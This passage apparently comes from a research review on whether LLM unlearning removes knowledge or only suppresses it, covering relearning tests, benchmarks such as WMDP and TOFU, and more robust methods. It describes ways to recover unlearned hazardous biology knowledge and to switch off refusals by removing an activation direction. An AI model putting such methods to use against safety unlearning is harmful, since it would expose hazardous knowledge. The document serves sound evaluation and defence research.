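The randomness of the birthdays is another possible explanation for their low recovery, but the results on the other datasets count against it. The model has to memorise each birthday in isolation, which might make it easier to remove and also prevent practice on some birthdays from bringing back others. However, the dates of historical events in Years are nearly as isolated. If isolation were the reason, recovery should have increased from birthdays to Years to WMDP to MMLU, but it was similar for the three pretrained datasets.

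The second part of that explanation also conflicts with two results on the birthdays themselves. Retraining on some birthdays brought back others after RMU, and it did so again in a stress test where Deeb and Roger made sure that the birthdays were still in the model. They froze the second half of the model's layers and trained the first half until accuracy on the birthdays reached 98%. They then froze the first half and applied gradient difference to the second half. This lowered accuracy to 35% on the birthdays to be forgotten and 82% on the others, although the layers trained on the birthdays had not changed. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays raised accuracy on the other forgotten birthdays to 83%.

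So the test can detect hidden birthdays, and its failure to find them after ordinary gradient difference suggests that they were mostly gone. But this doesn't show that the unlearning objective removed them. If fine-tuned facts are as fragile as Deeb and Roger suspect, fine-tuning on unrelated material might have removed them just as well, and the experiments include no control run to check this. The RMU result is some evidence against the idea that any further training would remove the birthdays, because RMU also involves further training and they survived it. However, RMU may have changed the relevant weights less. To settle the question, someone would have to take the model that had learned the birthdays, fine-tune it on unrelated text, retrain it on some of the birthdays, and test it on the others.

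### Relearning may restore a way of answering

Yoon and colleagues compared topical and syntactically similar relearning data on TOFU. They made Llama-2-7B-chat unlearn ten invented authors and tested it on questions that ask for an author's full name. One question describes an author born in Kuwait City on a certain date, and the answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The topical set contained all the other questions about the same ten authors, such as where Al-Kuwaiti was born. The syntactically similar set contained questions that ask for the full names of different authors.

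They measured similarity of form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer sentence).

The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the set with similar syntax and 0.23 for the topical set. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the author's exact full name.

The questions with similar syntax, which asked for other authors' names, restored more of the lost names than the topical questions did after all three unlearning methods tested: gradient ascent, NPO, and SCRUB, which pushes the model away from its original predictions on the forget set. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions with similar syntax restored lost names within a few steps, while the topical questions restored none, no matter how long relearning continued. A researcher who used only the topical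 questions would have concluded that the names were gone.

Yoon and colleagues explain this by dividing each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is") and a keyword (the name itself). They tracked the ratio

average loss on template tokens / average loss on keyword tokens,

which rose steadily during unlearning. Because the template recurs in many of the forget-set answers, each unlearning step suppresses it again, whereas each name appears in far fewer answers. The model therefore loses the standard way of beginning the answer more thoroughly than it loses the name. Relearning on other authors' names restores the beginning, and the right name can then follow.

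On this account, the similar form of the relearning data triggers the recovery but can't supply the answer. A model might guess "Al-Kuwaiti" from the birthplace in the question, but hardly "Basil Mahfouz", and the relearning set that worked best contained none of the missing names, while the topical set, which did contain them, worked less well. So the experiment is better evidence that the names survived than that relearning taught them. The objection has more force when the test is multiple choice, because a model that merely starts answering with a letter again will be right a quarter of the time by chance.

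### Does closer material restore more?

*BLUR* found that relearning on data closer in topic to the forgotten material usually restores more of it. The table shows how much of the original model's answers reappeared, as a ROUGE score from 0 to 1. RWKU is a benchmark of questions about 200 famous people.

| Forgotten topic and method | Unlearned | After closely related text | After less related text | After meaningless filler |
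|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| WMDP, gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| RWKU, gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| RWKU, NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The topical explanation fits the RWKU rows badly. In those rows, the closely related text was about films and celebrities, and the less related text was about popular car brands. The car text restored almost as much as the celebrity text after gradient ascent, and slightly more after NPO. It is hard to see how the car text could have taught the model about the famous people in the test.

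Most of the ordering disappeared when Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of training steps. They attribute the rest to similarity of form, but this is less convincing than their TOFU experiment. For Harry Potter, the three sets had similarity scores of 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18, which are too close to explain much.

Word overlap is also a poor measure of recovered knowledge. The unlearned WMDP models wrote partly garbled text. If their English became slightly more normal, it would overlap more with the original answers, which may be why filler raised the WMDP scores.

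### Paraphrasing the forget set

If unlearning mostly suppresses a template, varying the template should make unlearning affect the facts more. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning, a technique they call syntactic diversification. This cut the similarity between the forget set and the relearning questions about other authors' names from 0.45 to 0.22.

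With the rewritten questions, gradient ascent suppressed the template and the names about equally. After 50 steps of unlearning, none of the lost names returned during relearning. The model also forgot in fewer steps, which reduced the damage to other knowledge:

| Questions about | Average score, original wording | Average score, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Retained invented authors | 0.16 | 0.31 |
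| Real authors | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| World facts | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Both models were still badly damaged. On the retained authors, ROUGE was 0.10 with the original wording and 0.41 with the paraphrases, whereas TOFU models typically score close to 1 before unlearning.

We also do not know whether paraphrasing removed the names or only weakened this relearning test. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tends to need fewer examples when its format matches the one used for unlearning. They unlearned one model with multiple-choice questions and another with full documents, then retrained each on both formats. Yoon and colleagues' name questions matched the original forget set much better than the paraphrased one. For a fair comparison, the relearning questions for the model with the paraphrased forget set should be paraphrased just as heavily.

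### A higher score may not mean recovered knowledge

The August 2026 audit used existing models that had unlearned WMDP's biology material and measured their general knowledge with MMLU before and after the mathematics training. Two of the models had been trained with ILU, an addition meant to make unlearning withstand later fine-tuning. IDK-AP trains a model to say that it doesn't know.

| Method | Biology accuracy before and after | General accuracy before and after |
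|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1, 69.5 | 62.5, 59.2 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0, 57.8 | 65.3, 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8, 49.3 | 54.6, 52.8 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2, 44.3 | 54.7, 57.1 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2, 40.4 | 47.3, 41.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4, 54.1 | 24.9, 54.7 |

Gradient difference had reduced both scores to about the level of guessing, and mathematics training raised them by 28 and 30 points. The rise in the general score suggests that gradient difference had damaged the whole model and that the training partly repaired it. The biology knowledge must have survived in some form, since the mathematics problems didn't contain it. But its return gives no reason to think that gradient difference had suppressed it in particular, as a researcher looking only at the biology score might conclude. With RMU, by contrast, biology rose by 41 points while general accuracy fell slightly, so general repair can't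 explain the gain.

Even a gain confined to biology can overstate how much knowledge was still in the model. The audit also tried to undo unlearning without retraining, by removing from the model's activations the direction in which unlearning had shifted them on hazardous text. This raised biology accuracy from 28.0% to 53.9% for RMU and from 34.3% to 57.9% for RMU with ILU. But the models' written reasoning supported the chosen answer in only 40% of the newly correct cases for RMU and 47% for RMU with ILU. In the rest, it contradicted the answer, made no sense or didn't support it.

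Some of this is luck. If a model scores 53.9% on four-option questions by knowing some answers and guessing the rest, it knows about 39% and guesses another 15% correctly, so more than a quarter of its correct answers are lucky. Even on questions they had answered correctly all along, the unlearned models gave reasoning that supported the answer in only 63% of cases for RMU and 60% for RMU with ILU. The 40% and 47% should therefore be compared with about 60%, not with 100%. On that comparison, most of the recovered answers look about as sound as the ones these models never lost, though the samples were small. An even smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern, but the reader knew which answers had been recovered.

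NPO is a clearer case of a misleading score. The NPO model's biology accuracy rose by 22.5 points after the mathematics training, but its written answers were incoherent. The score depends only on which answer the model assigns the highest probability, so it can improve even when the model cannot state or explain the answer.

Feng and colleagues found the same problem by scoring identical questions in two ways. One method takes the letter (A, B, C or D) that the model considers most probable, and the other compares the average log-probability of each answer's full text. After relearning, unlearned models tended to return to their original accuracy on WMDP biology when scored by letter, but not when scored by text, especially after unlearning with NPO. The gap was even larger with the optimised prompts: accuracy was 53.9% by letter and 26.3% when the model had to write the answer.

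Deeb and Roger's 88% recovery rate also comes from multiple-choice tests, so it may overstate how much a user could get the model to explain. It is still strong evidence that the information survived, because a model without it could not keep choosing the right option. To find out whether someone could use the knowledge, researchers would also need to test written answers.

### When nothing comes back

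A model that recovers nothing may have lost the knowledge, or it may be too damaged to show it. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, retrained every unlearned version of Llama-3.1-8B in the same way, with five passes over 50 documents from WMDP's forget set. The original model scored 57.0% on the hazardous questions, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, and 65.7% on general knowledge.

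| Method | Hazardous questions, unlearned | Points regained | General knowledge, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.4% | 27.4 | 64.7% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.3% | 30.2 | 61.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.7% | 1.2 or less | 26.8% |
| Gradient difference | 25.7% | 1.2 or less | 24.0% |

Models unlearned with gradient ascent and gradient difference regained almost nothing, while the model unlearned with RMU regained nearly everything it had lost. This doesn't show that the first two methods were more thorough, because their models scored close to guessing on general knowledge and could hardly answer any questions at all. Models unlearned with three other methods also regained almost nothing, but this was because the methods had barely changed them, so there was nothing to regain.

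Ataee and Triantafillou also measure damage by how much the Fisher information of a model's weights differs from its value before unlearning. On Wikipedia text, it had changed by more than 11% in the models that collapsed and recovered little, and by about 2% or less in those that recovered. An ordinary test of general knowledge detects the same damage in these models with less work.

The same study shows that a collapsed model can recover. During relearning after gradient ascent, a different model, Zephyr-7B, gained 16.5 points on the hazardous questions, and its general accuracy rose from 26.3% to 54.5%. Ataee and Triantafillou tested only one amount of relearning, so their Llama models might also have recovered with more. How resistant a collapsed model appears can therefore depend on the amount of relearning in the test.

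A test that uses the wrong method can also miss facts that remain in a model that works normally. In one model in the audit, RMU with ILU, removing a single direction from the activations reliably switched off refusals. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 98% to 0%, but none of the biology knowledge was recovered. Removing the direction associated with hazardous text recovered 61% of the lost biology accuracy, as did training on mathematics.

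How much relearning recovers also depends on the training settings. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method that adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text to make fine-tuning harder. They tried more learning rates and training lengths than in their main experiments, and eventually matched the accuracy they got by fine-tuning the original model. Yoon and colleagues found that relearning with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices and so takes less compute, recovered facts faster and more fully than updating every weight.

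Researchers who find no recovery can test their relearning procedure on a model that they know contains hidden facts, such as the one in which Deeb and Roger froze the layers that had learned the birthdays. If the procedure recovers those facts but not the unlearned ones, it is at least strong enough to undo that kind of hiding. It may still fail to recover facts that an unlearning method has hidden in a different way.

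## What should change in unlearning methods and in the claims made for them?

An unlearning method that damages the whole model needs more targeted updates, while one that only suppresses facts needs to change the weights more deeply. Deeper changes tend to do more damage, so fixing one fault can make the other worse.

| Response | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting the updates | General damage, and the recovery that follows when relearning repairs it | Needs text that represents what the model should keep |
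| JensUn's bounded loss | Runaway training and early damage | Teaches a fixed refusal that a retrained model would not give |
| Moving the weights further from the original | Suppression | Lower accuracy on everything else |
| Distilling into a fresh model | Suppression | Much of the compute of retraining |

### Updates that avoid shared knowledge

Gradient difference damages retained knowledge and then tries to repair it. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, tried to prevent the damage instead. Let g_u be the gradient of the unlearning loss for one weight, and g_r the gradient of the loss on retained text. An unlearning step moves the weight by −η g_u, which changes the retained loss by about

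−η g_u g_r.

Updating a weight lowers the retained loss if its two gradients have the same sign and raises it if they differ, so MUDMAN updates only the weights for which the signs agree. On models with up to a billion parameters, this rule accounted for most of MUDMAN's advantage over TAR, an older method that trains a model against simulated relearning. The rule adds little computation, because most methods compute the retained gradient anyway. But, like a retain term, it protects only the knowledge the model uses on the retained text.

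Filtering weights one at a time does not prevent all damage to other knowledge. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) found that an update to unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" would also weaken "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly, because the two sentences produce very similar activations. Their method, CIR, finds the directions that recur in the activations and gradients of many texts and removes them before computing each update, so that what remains is mostly specific to the fact being unlearned. Unlearning 112 biology facts took about four minutes on one GPU.

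Sondej and Yang also did 50 unlearning runs and followed each with the same relearning. Forgetting that occurred before the retained loss had risen by 0.1% survived relearning, while later forgetting was usually reversible. We would expect this if relearning mainly repairs general damage and restores the target facts along with everything else. However, they found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest value at which the pattern held, so it may not apply to other models.

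*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) developed the idea further. The method calculates the gradient on the forget set, finds its 512 strongest directions, shrinks each one in proportion to its strength, and then updates the model once. A run takes 5 to 20 minutes. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, about a third of the measured weight change during relearning lay in the 50 strongest directions. About a third of the change made by standard unlearning methods also lay there, compared with only 6% of RepSelect's. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports that relearning restores the dominant directions first.

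In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect lowered the probability of the forgotten answers after relearning by 4 to 40 times as much as the best standard method. This ratio somewhat overstates RepSelect's advantage, because Sondej, Yang and Mahdi stopped every method at the same small amount of general disruption, when NPO and RMU had barely unlearned the biology facts. RepSelect also worked less well on tendencies than on facts. For harmful text about animal abuse, the probability per token after relearning was only about 13% below the original model's.

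Resistance to relearning is also weaker evidence of removal for a method like this. If an edit lies in directions that relearning hardly changes, relearning will fail to undo it whether the edit erased the fact or only blocked it. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi partly addressed this problem by relearning only in the directions that RepSelect edits. On the biology facts, the answer probability rose from 0.017 to 0.023, compared with 0.033 under ordinary relearning. So restricting relearning to those directions did not recover the facts, although another procedure might.

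### The JensUn loss

JensUn, which teaches the model to answer "No idea", uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence on both the forget set and the retain set:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q).

On the forget set, P is the model's distribution over the next token, and Q assigns all probability to the next token of the refusal. The divergence can't exceed log 2, so the loss can't grow without bound as it does under gradient ascent.

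The bound matters less than how gently training starts. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the correct refusal token. *Unlearning That Lasts* derives the total size of the gradient on the model's raw token scores. It is 2(1 − q) for ordinary training on the refusal, and

q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q)

for JensUn. If q is 0.001 at the start, these come to about 2 and 0.007. The term that protects retained answers has no gradient on the first step, so ordinary refusal training changes the model a great deal before that term takes effect. JensUn's push peaks at about 0.31, when q is roughly a third, then shrinks again as the model learns the refusal.

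On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, JensUn lowered accuracy on 100 little-known historical facts from 76% to zero. A fact counted as known if the model answered any of many rephrased questions about it. Accuracy on retained questions fell from 60.1% to 56.0% with JensUn and to 46.8% with gradient difference. JensUn protected accuracy on retained questions much less when those in the test differed completely from those in training. After a Phi-3 model unlearned ten famous people from the RWKU benchmark, its accuracy on retained questions fell from 60.8% to 42.4%.

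JensUn therefore addresses runaway damage, and it held up fairly well in several relearning tests. But its loss doesn't require the model to lose the fact. A model can learn to say "No idea" while the answer remains in its weights, and a model that had never read about Ansgar Pell would probably guess a city rather than say this.

### Moving the weights further

To address suppression, Siddiqui and colleagues examined where the retrained reference model lies in weight space relative to the original image classifier. They mixed the two models' weights in varying proportions, and accuracy collapsed partway between them. Accuracy did not collapse when they mixed the original's weights with those of an unlearned model that recovered easily, so unlearning had left that model in the same region as the original.

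They then designed methods to push the model out of that region. One adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retained pictures. Another trains on the retained pictures while maximising ‖θ − θ₀‖, the distance between the current and original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. The methods also trained on the whole retained set, which is impractical for a large language model.

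Distance is also easy to gain by wrecking a model. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, argue that it matters more which weights move. A weight's gradient is proportional to the activation it receives, so training on retained text can't change a weight that receives no activation from such text. An edit to that weight will survive. They score an unlearning run by

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

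where D holds the squared change in each weight, F measures how much more each weight matters for the forget set than for the retain set, and R measures the reverse.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 30 unlearned models that still worked. The score's rank correlation with the amount of forgotten text that relearning restored was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. When they left out models made with their own method, the correlation was −0.74 for the score and −0.10 for distance. The score mainly separates methods that delete selected weights from methods that change all weights slightly, and it ranks the latter only coarsely.

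Their own method deletes the weights that matter most for the forget set relative to the retain set. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and training on retained data recovered none of the lost accuracy. But the method was hardly selective, since general knowledge fell almost as much, from 78.8% to 66.8%.

### Distillation into a fresh model

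*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that outputs can't establish removal. The researchers wanted to remove Korean from a 100-million-parameter model they had trained on equal amounts of English and Korean. They also trained a reference model on the English alone and used it as the teacher for two students in distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. One student started from the model that knew Korean, and the other from random weights.

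Both students came to match the reference almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English. Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean. The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the other student learned it about as slowly as the reference. They got the same result with arithmetic, where the skills to be removed were multiplication and division. So a model can behave almost exactly like the retrained reference and still retain the capability that unlearning was supposed to remove.

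In practice no such reference exists to copy, so Lee and colleagues first unlearned the skill with a standard method and then distilled the unlearned model into a fresh one. This student relearned the skill much more slowly than the unlearned model. It never had the old weights, and the teacher's outputs no longer showed the skill.

Training a fresh model costs nearly as much as retraining. A cheaper version, called UNDO, starts the student from damaged weights:

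θ_student = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN,

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. Larger values of α gave more resistance and needed more training to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the unwanted data, and used 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas retraining requires someone to find all the unwanted text first.

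The results on hazardous knowledge were less impressive. On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO made relearning slower but lowered general knowledge by 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar balance between the two. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training data. Distillation also passes on the teacher's faults. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, and distillation helped less than it did with a better teacher. A selective unlearning method is therefore still useful as the first step.

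Sondej, Yang and Mahdi present RepSelect as evidence that unlearning can last without the compute that distillation requires. The two sets of experiments don't settle whether distillation is necessary, because they tested different things. RepSelect targets narrow facts and wasn't compared with a model retrained without the target data, while Lee and colleagues removed whole skills and compared relearning speeds with such a model. A developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one can unlearn first with little extra compute. For anyone else, selective updates take much less compute than distillation but are less well tested.

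### When is it unlearning?

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers apply the term "machine unlearning" too loosely. They would reserve it for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set F from a model trained on data D. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many models. Their definition therefore compares distributions of models:

Dist(unlearned models, models retrained on D without F) ≤ τ,

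where Dist is any reasonable measure of difference, in weights or in behaviour, and τ is the tolerance.

A wrong answer is weak evidence of whether a method meets this standard. A retrained model may still answer partly correctly, because it can guess or because the same fact appears elsewhere in its data. A model that refuses every question would score lower on the forget set, which many benchmarks count as better, but it would be less like the retrained model. By this definition, WMDP measures suppression of a capability, and gradient ascent and NPO are ways of making chosen outputs less likely.

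The position paper also points out that a model can learn more from data than their content. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission and later has to remove them. After unlearning, the model might fail every question in that set and still be better at mathematics from having trained on the solutions. If a model retrained without them would lack that ability, the unlearned model should lack it too.

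One objection is that nobody can retrain a frontier model for each unlearning request. Yoon, Jun and No reply that this difficulty doesn't change what it means to claim that a model has unlearned something. Researchers can compare the model with a stated substitute for the retrained one, or claim only that it no longer gives the answer. Lee and colleagues' experiment suggests a stricter reading of the definition, since a test that compared only outputs would have passed the student model that still retained Korean. The position paper therefore recommends recovery tests as well as output comparisons.

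Another objection is that it may be enough for a model to stop giving the answers. The position paper accepts this where the only aim is to control what users see. If a company serves a model through an interface and users can't change its weights, reliable suppression prevents most of the harm, even if the facts are still in the model. Suppression isn't enough if the company releases the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, because ordinary training can then restore the facts. It also isn't enough if the developer has a duty to remove the influence of someone's data, because the data still influence the model even when they don't appear in its answers.

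### Forgetting and privacy

Even behind an interface, people can ask a model for the same information in many ways. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) argue that privacy depends on information being inaccessible by every route that matters, while most benchmarks test only one. They translated TOFU into four other languages, made Llama 3 unlearn 10% of its invented authors in English, and tested the model in each language. It passed TOFU's forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi's own script. When the model unlearned in Hindi, the forgetting did not carry over reliably to other languages.

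The result supports testing more than one language, but it doesn't show that anyone could recover the facts in Hindi. A damaged model can also fail TOFU's test, and general ability varied a good deal across these runs. Measuring accuracy on each fact, with a control run in each language, would show whether the model could still answer correctly in Hindi after unlearning.

Lizzo and Heck propose three levels of testing: the original questions, the same questions in other forms or languages, and attempts to recover the knowledge, including by relearning. They accept that no set of tests can certify deletion. A paper can still report which tests were run and make claims that readers can check, such as "the model no longer answers these questions in English."

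### What a paper should report

A paper that claims selective and lasting unlearning should report at least the following.

| Report | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A control run from the same checkpoint, matched on amount of training and, if possible, on general damage | Shows what ordinary training would have removed |
| The overlap between the items lost in the two runs, beside the overlap expected by chance | Shows whether the runs lost the same items |
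| Losses among retained items that neither run practised, with close and distant items listed separately | Shows how far the damage spread |
| Recovery after relearning, measured on held-out items in both runs | Shows which losses last |
| A retrained reference or a stated substitute, given the same relearning | Shows what a model without the data would answer, and how fast it would learn |

Relearning tests should also include a short training run on an unrelated task, to check whether the model resists relearning in particular or learning in general. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained unlearned models to resist simulated relearning while staying close to a reference model on retained data. When the reference had not received the simulated training, the unlearned model resisted relearning but became worse at learning new tasks. Giving the reference the same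 training avoided this. With this change, relearning on a tenth of the forget set restored 28.8 points less on average across twelve settings than without the defence, and accuracy on new tasks rose by 3.5 points.

For facts that a model learned through fine-tuning, everything in the table is feasible, since the control and the reference each take one more fine-tuning run. Some recent work already comes close to doing all of it. The RepSelect experiments stop every method at the same level of disruption and relearn on held-out data, so adding ordinary fine-tuning, stopped at that level, would provide a control.

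For facts learned in pretraining, the reference model is hard to obtain. Yoon, Jun and No suggest using a checkpoint saved before the model saw the data, or repeating the study on a model small enough to retrain. But an early checkpoint lacks much else that the later model knows, and a small model may store facts differently, so the paper should also state how its substitute differs from retraining the original model without the data.
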